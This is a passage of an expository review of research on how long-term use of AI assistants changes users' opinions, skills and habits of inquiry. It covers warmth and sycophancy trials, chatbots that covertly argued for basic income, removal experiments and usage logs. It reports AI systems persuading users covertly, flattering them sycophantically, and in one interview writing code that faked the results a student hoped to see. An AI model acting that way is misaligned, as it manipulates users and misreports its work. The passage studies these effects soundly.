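For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an assistant every weekday for four weeks. They set its warmth at one of five levels by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the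 twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired slightly of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones.

A balanced assistant could win people over in the same gradual way, though warmth is different from agreement, and the sycophantic assistant kept its advantage in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. Over those weeks, people's feeling of being understood grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. Kirk and colleagues also found that people became more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less engaging.

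In both trials, the researchers paid people to keep talking to the assistant they were assigned. Outside a study, some people would stop using a balanced assistant within days.

### A few passing arguments in eight weeks

Velez and colleagues ran a longer trial, but they varied the assistant's position on a single issue, universal basic income. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

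Participants in the hidden-argument group rarely encountered the arguments. They had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, and basic income came up in 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even among participants who encountered the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

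The effect did not build up either. In seven weekly surveys during the treatment, the difference between the groups stayed close to zero. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD. Among those with an opening at any point in the previous week, it was 0.059 SD. This is what we would expect if each remark shifted opinion briefly and then wore off, but the comparison is only suggestive because people chose what to talk about.

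Some users noticed a difference. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, those who had the altered one rated it 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages. The differences in perceived persuasion and bias were only a little over a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, so most people either missed the arguments or did not mind them.

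### From one argument to a style of reply

People could disagree about what this means for a multi-perspective default. Someone who expects the default to matter can point out that people received little of the treatment. A chatbot can only argue about basic income when the conversation touches on money or work, but a style of reply can appear whatever the subject. Ines gets the three perspectives in all of her 60 or so conversations about rent control. Her case is also more like the open conversation, because the perspectives are the answer she asked for. In the open conversation, the chatbot wrote a median of 212 words about basic income instead of 54.

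Opinion may also be the wrong outcome to measure. Someone who hears for the second time that basic income would help people between jobs learns nothing new, so it is unsurprising that repetition didn't increase the effect. Practising a procedure on new material is different, because each case gives new practice. On this view, the trial shows that a few stray sentences don't change people's minds about a policy, but leaves open whether people would learn a way of handling disagreement from 60 complete examples.

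A sceptic can reply that the default would reach most people about as rarely as the arguments did. A multi-perspective default applies to contested questions, which most people, unlike Ines, seldom ask. On Velez and colleagues' platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and the 2026 midterm elections in about 0.7%. If politics, public policy and social issues together make up 5.75% of conversations, as Anthropic found for Claude, then someone with 65 conversations in eight weeks would see a balanced reply about four times. A developer could reach far more people by extending the default to personal advice, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no gain in humility from an assistant that was neutral in every conversation.

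The sceptic can add that changing someone's opinion is easier than changing how she inquires and argues. An argument about basic income states the conclusion the user is meant to accept. To learn a method from a balanced reply, she has to notice its structure, see the point of it and try it in another setting, unprompted. If people barely respond to direct arguments they meet in passing, they seem unlikely to absorb a method that is never stated from replies they read about as casually.

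Both arguments have force, and they differ mainly on the role of attention. Brief remarks on a side issue had little effect, but the open conversation shows that people respond strongly to remarks on the subject they are discussing. The assistant's replies to Ines are about rent control, which is what she is discussing, so they can reasonably be expected to affect her views on it. That expectation does not extend to her habits of argument, because she is paying attention to the rents and repairs, not to how the assistant organised them.

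### Balanced answers against one-sided ones

Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that came closer to varying balance itself. For nine days in July 2026, their chatbot followed one of two instructions whenever a user raised social media. For half of the 4,423 people enrolled, it argued that social media is good for mental health and did not volunteer any harms. For the other half, it gave benefits and harms roughly equal weight, stressed that the evidence was mixed, and helped the user weigh the considerations without giving a verdict.

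The researchers measured opinion with five questions and repeated them for more than two months after removing both instructions. The table shows the difference between the groups. Positive numbers mean the one-sided group was more favourable to social media.

| When the researchers asked | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| During the nine days | 0.17 |
| 3 weeks later | 0.10 |
| 5 weeks later | 0.06 |
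| 6 weeks later | 0.07 |
| 7 weeks later | 0.08 |
| 8 weeks later | 0.06 |
| About 9 weeks later | 0.03 |

By the end, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that looked fairly durable at three weeks had mostly disappeared by nine, which is a reason for caution about the many experiments that stop after two or three weeks. The effect on one belief persisted more than the others. Until the eighth week, people who had heard only the favourable case were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

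The balanced version is the closest thing in these trials to Ines's assistant, but here it served as the comparison condition. No participants used a chatbot without either instruction, so the figures show how far the two groups diverged but not which group changed. The five questions measured opinions about social media, so they could not show whether reading both sides had made people more willing to look for a second side on other subjects.

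### Does mere repetition change people?

Several trials suggest that what users do with an assistant, and for how long, can matter more than small differences in its design. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the user, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. People felt 0.19 SD closer to the chatbot each day and rated it increasingly competent and useful. Personalisation made no difference to any of these trends.

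Akbulut and colleagues attribute the trends to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone had five sessions and no group went without a chatbot. People's answers may have changed for other reasons, such as growing used to the questionnaire after five days of the same questions. In the trial's most striking result, people became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice after five days with the plain chatbot or the one with memory, but not with the one with the profile. The experiment supports a difference between versions, at least for experts, where it was clearest. It is less certain that the plain chatbot caused the drop, because there was no group without a chatbot for comparison.

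In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic. The first version of the paper reported small differences between these conditions in outcomes such as loneliness. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but finds that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

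A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), did find that the assigned topic affected where people would take a problem. Over the four weeks, the share of participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) Nearly all of the change came from those who had personal or open-ended conversations.

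| Assigned topic | Would choose AI for personal issues: before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal, such as history and technology | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The groups started at different levels despite random assignment, but the contrast with the impersonal group remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for this. They recorded people's stated choices, not whom they actually went to.

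Members of the impersonal group also talked to ChatGPT every day for a month, but they became no more inclined to bring it a personal problem. The others seem to have learned specifically that the assistant is good for conversations about personal problems. By analogy, six months of questions about rent control could make Ines quicker to ask her assistant about housing without changing where she goes with a worry about her father's care.

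### Trials closer to reasoning

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant could change the principles people apply to moral questions, which are closer to reasoning itself than humility or preferences are. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two assistants built on GPT-4o. One argued from fixed moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Two weeks after that, the participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

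The researchers estimated each person's leaning towards rules and towards consequences separately, using a method called process dissociation. In half of the dilemmas a harmful act would do more good than harm overall, and in the other half it would not. Suppose someone rejects 90% of the harmful acts that do no net good and 60% of those that do. Her score for consequences, U, is the difference that the good outcome makes to her judgements:

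U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

Her score for rules, D, is how often she rejects a beneficial harm when consequences are not deciding the matter:

D = 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86

Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based assistant scored 0.90 SD higher on rules than the other group, and people who had talked to the consequence-based one scored 0.98 SD higher on consequences. Two weeks later, with no assistant, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73 SD. These differences came from a single round of conversations and are much larger than any in the trials lasting several weeks.

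Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles, but both scores are calculated from verdicts on the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who remembered deciding that it was wrong to sacrifice a passenger would get the same score as someone who had adopted a rule against it. In the single-session experiment described earlier, Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma after their chat, and the shift in values had almost vanished within the hour. The contrast suggests that the scores partly reflect memory for particular cases. However, Lyu and colleagues' second experiment found that the assistants also affected how people evaluated social and political policies, which is some evidence that the effect extended beyond the dilemmas.

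Each of these assistants promoted a single principle, and people moved towards it. A multi-perspective assistant would present both principles, and their effects might cancel out. Ines could finish six months with the same moral leanings and still have learned to ask what each principle implies. Scores for rules and consequences would not show this, because they measure only which way someone leans.

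Teachers have tried assistants for a whole term and seen little improvement on general tests of thinking. *Using AI-Generated Feedback to Improve Critical Thinking and Writing Proficiency* (2026) compared learners before and after three months of feedback from an AI system. Their overall disposition to think critically rose by 0.05 SD, which could easily be due to chance, and open-mindedness did not change significantly. Scores for truth-seeking, meaning a willingness to follow the evidence even against one's own view, rose, but with only a before-and-after comparison, three months of ordinary teaching could have caused the increase. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) found no reliable change over a semester, but it had 19 students and could only have detected an improvement of about two-thirds of an SD, so it provides very little evidence either way.

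*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot that may help explain why such gains are hard to produce. Students on a research methods and statistics course used a Socratic assistant, designed to question them instead of supplying answers. They made no gains on a standardised test of critical thinking, though the test may not be sensitive to a single semester's work. The students also tended to use the assistant in a way its designers had not intended, most commonly to confirm something they already thought. Ines could do the same when shown three perspectives, by searching the economists' paragraph for the sentence that agrees with her.

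## Studies that took the assistant away

In a removal study, a random half of the participants use an assistant and then lose access to it before everyone takes the same test. Since nobody has help during the test, a difference between the groups should be an after-effect of the earlier help, which could be a skill or only a passing mood.

### Fractions and short texts

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the US. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Just over half the participants had a chatbot (GPT-5) in a sidebar for the first 12. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers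 and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up.

People who had lost access to the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group. They skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

However, these figures leave out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. The researchers wanted to exclude people who could not do basic fractions, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with the chatbot. That alone could explain the gap in solving. If the 43 would have got about one in ten of the test problems right, including them would lower the control group's score to 57%, the same as the chatbot group's.

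The second experiment fixed this problem. All 667 participants first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none of them or failed an attention check, about 12% of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to those three problems and disappeared at the same point as the chatbot. The chatbot group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The chatbot group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the chatbot group still performed worse, by about a third as much as in the first experiment, but the evidence that people gave up more easily was much weaker.

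The third experiment is closer to what Ines would have to do at lunch. Its 201 participants worked through problems in which they read two short texts that disagreed and chose, from four options, how the second author would respond to the first. In one pair, an analyst warned that abolishing library fines would mean longer queues and tighter budgets, and two researchers replied that such evaluations stop too soon. Participants did five problems with either the chatbot or a list of reading tips, then three alone. On those three, the chatbot group got 76% right and the reading-tips group 89%. The chatbot group also skipped more problems, 8% compared with 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

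Recognising the right reply from a list is easier than producing one, though. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among people who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of chatbot group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
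| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no chatbot) | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so we can't conclude from these results that asking for answers causes the damage or that asking for hints is safe. Those who said they had ignored it (third row) did 12 percentage points better than the control group. They hardly opened the chatbot, so it can't have taught them fractions. They were probably keener or more able in ways that didn't show up on three easy problems. The people who asked for answers may have been less keen from the start.

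### When the help teaches something

Help can also leave people better off, as in the undergraduate experiment mentioned earlier. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 students 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT, while the others had resources such as Google and Wikipedia. A week later, the students who could use ChatGPT scored 0.27 SD higher on unaided tests.

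The students allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.25 SD higher on a test straight afterwards. The gain had barely changed a week later, although one passage in the paper puts the later figure at 0.20 SD. Everyone also wrote a new essay that week without help. An AI grader scored the ChatGPT group's essays 0.42 points higher on a ten-point scale. Human graders scored them 0.58 points higher, but their marks varied so much that this difference is less certain.

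Some students used outside resources during the tests, which were meant to be unaided. In the group that had not been allowed ChatGPT, 5% broke the rules this way, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher in the group that had. Contractor and Reyes attribute about 40% of the immediate gain to this cheating. The cheating complicates the results on learning, but it is also a carry-over effect on how people look for information, since more students sought help against the rules after half an hour with access to an assistant.

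The two sets of experiments differ in what the chatbot replaced. In the fraction experiments, it did the exercise that the test would repeat. One of the three test problems had appeared earlier, so people in the control group had already tried it. In the undergraduate experiment, the test covered facts and concepts that ChatGPT could explain. In the chat logs, 57% of the students with access asked for such explanations. Students who mainly wanted explanations still did better on the essay a week later, while those who had ChatGPT draft text wrote better essays on the day but no better ones afterwards. Here too, students chose how to use it.

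A reply with three perspectives on rent control explains the dispute and also gives a finished answer to what the other side would say. If both findings apply to Ines, she should know more about rent control at lunch, but be no better, and perhaps slightly worse, at working out the opposing case on a subject she has never asked the assistant about.

### Four weeks of news and four months of essays

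In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and at the end. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of any mistakes. They then judged the same items again, followed by some new ones without the chatbot. The discussions raised accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

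The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting change, because by then they had gone two weeks without the chatbot. The accuracy of those judgements fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall came partly from tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot, and that people recovered between sessions. The larger fall came almost entirely from fake items, while people remained about as good at recognising real ones.

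Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so this was not a full removal study. A group that judged the same items for four weeks without it might also have declined, for instance out of boredom. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked this comparison. The results cover only 67 of the 105 people recruited, because 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

One participant described the problem Ines faces. The chatbot had stressed checking several sources, but the participant commented, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process." When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be less accurate during the discussion but more accurate alone afterwards. When it played devil's advocate, they tended to be less accurate both during the discussion and afterwards. That result would be discouraging for anyone designing an assistant to raise objections, but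 it rests on only six cases, and the researchers looked at 21 kinds of conversational move, so a few were likely to stand out by chance.

A better-known study lasted longer but provides less evidence about carry-over. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write three essays over several months with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. Eighteen people returned for a fourth essay, in which former ChatGPT users wrote alone and people who had written alone got ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related, in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were less engaged, and call the harm they see in relying on ChatGPT "cognitive debt".

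Kovanovic and Marrone (2025), in *ChatGPT and "cognitive debt"*, offer a simpler explanation. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users were writing alone for the first time, while the people who had always written alone had already practised three times. The former ChatGPT users' engagement was slightly higher than the other group's had been in its first session, as we would expect if they were just beginners.

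Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that such a study would need about 159 people. They also found that the original paper contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays more accurately after the switch. The fourth essay reused earlier topics, so familiarity may have affected the results. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about the arguments in their essays but did not report the answers, which would have been relevant to the question about argument. They ask people, in the *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, not to say that language models "make you stop thinking".

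### Two weeks without any assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people give up an assistant they already use regularly, which laboratory sessions cannot show. The researchers recruited 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid a random half to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses for common assistants. Unlike the fraction experiments, this one compared users who stopped with users who carried on, and had no group that had never used an assistant.

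Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Few participants had used ChatGPT for company, and 84% had used it most often for productivity.

At follow-up, the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the others, although the ChatGPT records that some participants shared show no significant difference. If they were still using it less, that may partly explain their lower loneliness. More of the two-week group completed the main surveys, 86% compared with 74%, perhaps because they could earn an $80 bonus instead of less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but such adjustments can only use what the researchers know about those who left.

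When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. These participants had, for example, asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. The share is small, but the question was about social life in general, so others may have done the same without mentioning it.

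Whom people ask is part of how they inquire. Suppose Ines asks her uncle, who lets two flats, about rent control. She hears the landlords' case from someone who believes it and will object if she summarises it badly. He may also ask what she thinks, but he will probably leave out the tenants' case. If she instead asks a friend who shares her views, she may hear no objections. So asking people more often could improve her inquiry or narrow it.

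Zhao and colleagues did not measure reasoning, so they cannot say which happened. Two weeks after the break, participants in the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD on each measure, but people can feel more competent without weighing evidence any better. The study suggests that at least some regular users can quickly go back to asking other people. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. If habits of inquiry follow the same pattern, years of moderate use could matter more than a few intense weeks, though long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

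### Lost practice, contrast or frustration

People can do worse after losing an assistant even if it hasn't damaged any of their abilities. In the fraction experiments, the chatbot users may have done worse because they missed 11 or 12 rounds of practice. The control group in the second experiment did about as well on the final problems as on the easier ones at the start, which suggests that practice helped. People who used the chatbot for answers did 11 percentage points worse on the final problems than on the first ones, but they might have done just as badly if they had spent the time on something unrelated to fractions.

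Liu and colleagues suggest that a contrast effect may also discourage people. After a few instant answers, working out a fraction by hand feels slower and harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out that they could have solved it.

The participants may instead have been annoyed at losing the chatbot. They were told in the instructions that it would be unavailable for some problems, but it disappeared without further notice, and they had no financial reason to keep trying. The control group also lost a sidebar, but most of them would probably not have missed it because it listed solutions they had already seen.

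Different experiments could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Compared with people who had no practice and no chatbot | After a week's delay | On an unrelated task straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | No worse | Still behind people who practised, unless they have forgotten what they learned | No effect |
| Contrast with easy help | Worse | Mostly recovered | Give up sooner |
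| Frustration at removal | Worse | Recovered | Give up sooner |

Contrast and frustration would produce similar results, so researchers would need to vary how the help ends to tell them apart. Telling people exactly when they will lose the chatbot should reduce frustration but not contrast. Making the chatbot as slow as a person at solving each problem should reduce contrast, because working alone would no longer seem slow, but losing the chatbot would still be frustrating.

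None of the experiments described here included a group that did no practice, but the delayed tests offer some clues about whether the declines last. In the news study, the smaller fall at the start of sessions suggests that much of the decline was temporary. But Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss, which is hard to attribute to momentary annoyance.

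To isolate the effect of a default, researchers could give two groups assistants that differ only in how they reply, then remove both. Since both groups would lose their help, frustration should affect them about equally. Bastani and colleagues did something close to this with high-school students practising maths in Turkey. According to Contractor and Reyes, students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 0.19 SD lower without it than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving solutions, which prevented at least part of this harm. The way the assistant replied therefore affected how students performed after they lost access to it.

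Ines's assistant is more like the unrestricted version because it supplies the opposing arguments. An assistant that asked her what landlords might say before telling her would be closer to the hints.

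## What ordinary use shows: logs, surveys and interviews

Most of the experiments described so far ended within weeks, but many people have now used AI assistants for years. Researchers study these users through stored conversations (logs), recordings of speech, surveys and interviews. Nobody randomly assigned them to use an assistant, so the evidence shows what they do more clearly than why.

### Newcomers and veterans

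Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users in February 2026 who had signed up at least six months earlier with all other users. The longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points between people doing the same kind of task. Longer-term users were also more likely to refine their work with Claude over several turns and less likely to hand over a whole task.

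People may learn this from experience, or the people who stay may have been different all along. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half question Claude's answers in 10% of their conversations and half in 30%, so the average is 20%. Over six months, 40 people from the first half and 10 from the second stop using Claude. The remaining 50 question its answers in 26% of conversations on average, although none of them has changed. Anthropic acknowledges this problem (survivorship bias) and adds that early adopters may have been more technical. It adjusted for task, country and model, but people who stay may also differ in ways that logs don't record.

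Following the same people over time avoids this problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analysed the conversations of 11,905 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Individuals changed very little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, judging by sentence length, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most. The changes among Copilot's users as a whole were about three times as large, because later newcomers behaved differently from earlier ones. Differences between heavy and light users were ten times as large, but the heavy users had stood out from the start, so anyone comparing only these two groups could have mistaken the differences for learning.

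In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. They found that regular users kept bringing new kinds of task but settled within about five sessions on two to four ways of wording their requests. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This gap may only reflect how polite the users already were. Zhu and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences, but they couldn't compare the same person with and without an early "please".

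Users began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, much as one would expect from habit research after a change of surroundings. If Ines is like them, she settled on a way of questioning her assistant in the first two weeks, and it changed little over the next 50 or so conversations. But sentence length and wording are crude measures, since Ines could start asking for the landlords' strongest argument in sentences just like her old ones.

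### Whether people question the answers

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used Claude to look for 11 behaviours, such as checking facts, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. These conversations were 5.6 times as likely as the rest to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. Persistence may encourage such challenges, but a longer conversation also has more room for them. The sample left out quick exchanges, so it probably overstates how often people refine answers in general.

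When Claude produced something such as a document or code, people gave fuller instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic suggests that people may not question work that looks finished, though they may also be testing it elsewhere. A tidy reply with three perspectives could discourage questions in the same way. Users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30% of conversations, which suggests that many people don't change an assistant's defaults.

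Researchers outside the company have since studied Claude conversations too. Anthropic (2026) reports that a Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output rather than copying it. How well they understood the output varied. To protect privacy, Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

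### Asking for a verdict

A person who has learned to consider several views might start asking for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied something similar by dividing people's questions about their own lives into requests for a judgement, such as whether a manager's criticism was unfair, and requests for help in reaching one, such as what might make it fair or unfair. In two public collections of conversations, more than 90% of the personal questions about what to believe were requests for a judgement. People seldom ask for several perspectives, so a multi-perspective default mostly gives users something they didn't request.

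Cheng and colleagues also collected analyses of ChatGPT or Claude histories from 52 people in the US, covering 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. When a given person asked a personal question, the odds that they handed the judgement over to the assistant rose by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Someone who started by doing this for 50% of their personal questions would do it for 58% after one year and 66% after two.

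This estimate compares people with their own earlier behaviour, so the arrival of new users can't explain it. But the assistants improved greatly over those years, and people may have asked for more verdicts because the verdicts got better. Requests for verdicts also did not become a significantly larger share of all messages, partly because people asked the assistant to write fewer personal messages for them. In WildChat, the overall share of personal questions that asked the assistant to make the judgement did not change significantly.

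Cheng and colleagues analysed the messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial to see whether an assistant's behaviour affects how often people ask it to make judgements for them. People did so in 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. At about 94 messages per person, the difference is roughly one message over the three weeks. The trends over time did not differ significantly between the groups. People seem to have responded to the assistant they were using, with no sign of a habit building up. The challenging assistant drew about as many of these requests as the sycophantic one, which counts against the idea that pushback teaches independence.

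### Borrowed words

AI might influence how people speak even when they aren't using an assistant. The podcast study mentioned earlier tracked how often people said words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, before and after its release in late 2022. Because language is always changing, a rise in one word is weak evidence, but a sudden rise in many of these words, without a similar rise in comparable words, is much harder to explain by chance or fashion.

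Still, such a study can't show which speakers picked the words up from an assistant. Some may have been reading from notes that ChatGPT helped to write, and others may have copied colleagues or other podcasts. Even a rise in phrases like "on the other hand" would be weak evidence about how people argue, because speakers can use them without offering an opposing point.

### What people report about their own thinking

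Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* describes a 2025 survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which 319 knowledge workers gave 936 examples of using AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Many said their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it.

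Trust in AI may lead people to think less, but thinking less could also preserve their trust, since people who rarely check answers will rarely find mistakes. The task may also explain both the trust and the lack of thought, because a routine email needs little thought and people can safely leave it to AI. Lev Tankelevitch, a co-author of the survey, told Undark that people may review AI's work less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. All of these explanations could hold without anyone's habits having changed, and the survey didn't test how people think without AI.

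Other users were more positive in a survey by Anthropic (2026), which linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. About 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who most often delegated whole tasks were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic points out that people can lose skills while believing they are learning, so these answers don't rule out a loss of skill.

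People's reports of their own AI use can be unreliable, as Cheng and colleagues found with the people who shared their chat histories. Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked eight uses of AI for personal questions by how often they used each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. As a group, they ranked asking for relevant considerations and different perspectives second, but it came second to last in their messages. They may have understood the categories differently from the researchers, although nearly all accepted the analysis as accurate. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Ines could likewise sincerely tell a researcher that she always looks at both sides, even if she rarely does so unless her assistant does it for her.

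### Users who change course

Interviews can show how a change happens, though not how common it is. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university between May and September 2025 for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. All but one used language models. Twenty-eight worried about relying on them too much, and 20 worried about losing their ability to think for themselves.

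One doctoral student (P33) had let ChatGPT write the code for statistical analyses and eventually forgot how to set up a data frame, the basic table for storing data in the programming language R. P33 then spent two hours trying to get the model to perform an operation that P33 didn't understand well enough to describe, before learning it in half an hour from documentation and videos. Soon afterwards, P33 had a graph that stayed the same whatever data went into it, because ChatGPT had written a function that generated the results P33 hoped to see.

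P33 went back to looking things up first and used the model only as a last resort, helped by new lab rules against using it for some tasks. Nearly everyone in the study had set limits, such as not using AI for important writing, and 22 had stopped using it for particular tasks. Studies that measure only how much skill people lose could overstate the long-term harm, because some people notice the loss and correct it. Intending to change may not be enough, though. After seeing their own histories, 19 of Cheng and colleagues' 52 participants said they wanted to hand over fewer judgements, but nobody checked whether they did.

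P33 noticed the problem because the code failed. Ines is unlikely to get such a clear signal. If she can't think of the landlords' case at lunch, the conversation will move on, and she may leave thinking she argued well. Viana and colleagues acknowledge that interviews capture only what people are aware of, so interviews would miss this kind of loss. Their participants also volunteered, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to do so.

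Similar use can also affect people differently. One student who was still learning English relied on ChatGPT to express academic ideas but needed it less as their English improved. Another, who used to be confident in their English, now checks it with ChatGPT.

### Slow changes and short trials

In the logs, people changed little over six months with Copilot. Likewise, in the trials lasting weeks, the effects of hidden persuasion and of sycophancy did not grow with repetition. The surveys, logs and removal experiments all show that people differ greatly in how much of the thinking they do themselves.

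The trial and the donated histories differ most clearly on requests for a verdict, which rose steadily for years in the histories. The trial could easily have missed a change that slow. If one assistant had caused the entire 1.4-fold yearly rise in the odds of such a request and another had caused none, their users' odds would have differed by only about 2% after three weeks. That is equivalent to 50% versus 50.5% of personal questions, a difference far too small for the trial to detect.

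P33's loss also looks more serious than the declines in the removal experiments, because two years of delegation might make someone forget a skill they used to have. Half an hour with a chatbot can't do that, though it can leave someone short of practice or annoyed. But P33 is a single case, which the researchers chose to illustrate how risks build up, and nobody knows how many similar students kept their skills.

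Slow changes over years are therefore plausible, and short trials give little reason to dismiss them. It is harder to attribute them to an assistant's default behaviour. P33 lost a skill by letting the assistant do the work, which could have happened whether the assistant was blunt or balanced. The people who shared their histories used ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude, whose abilities and manner both changed over the period, so their records can't show whether a change came from how the assistant replied or from having one at all.

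## How durable change could be measured

An experiment that varied only how an assistant replies and ran for months instead of weeks could show what Ines would do in her seventh month. It would need a year and a few thousand participants.

### Three groups, six months, three tests

The researchers would recruit people who already use an assistant and randomly assign each of them to one of three versions for six months.

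| Group | What the assistant does with a contested question |
|---|---|
| No change | Answers as it did before the study |
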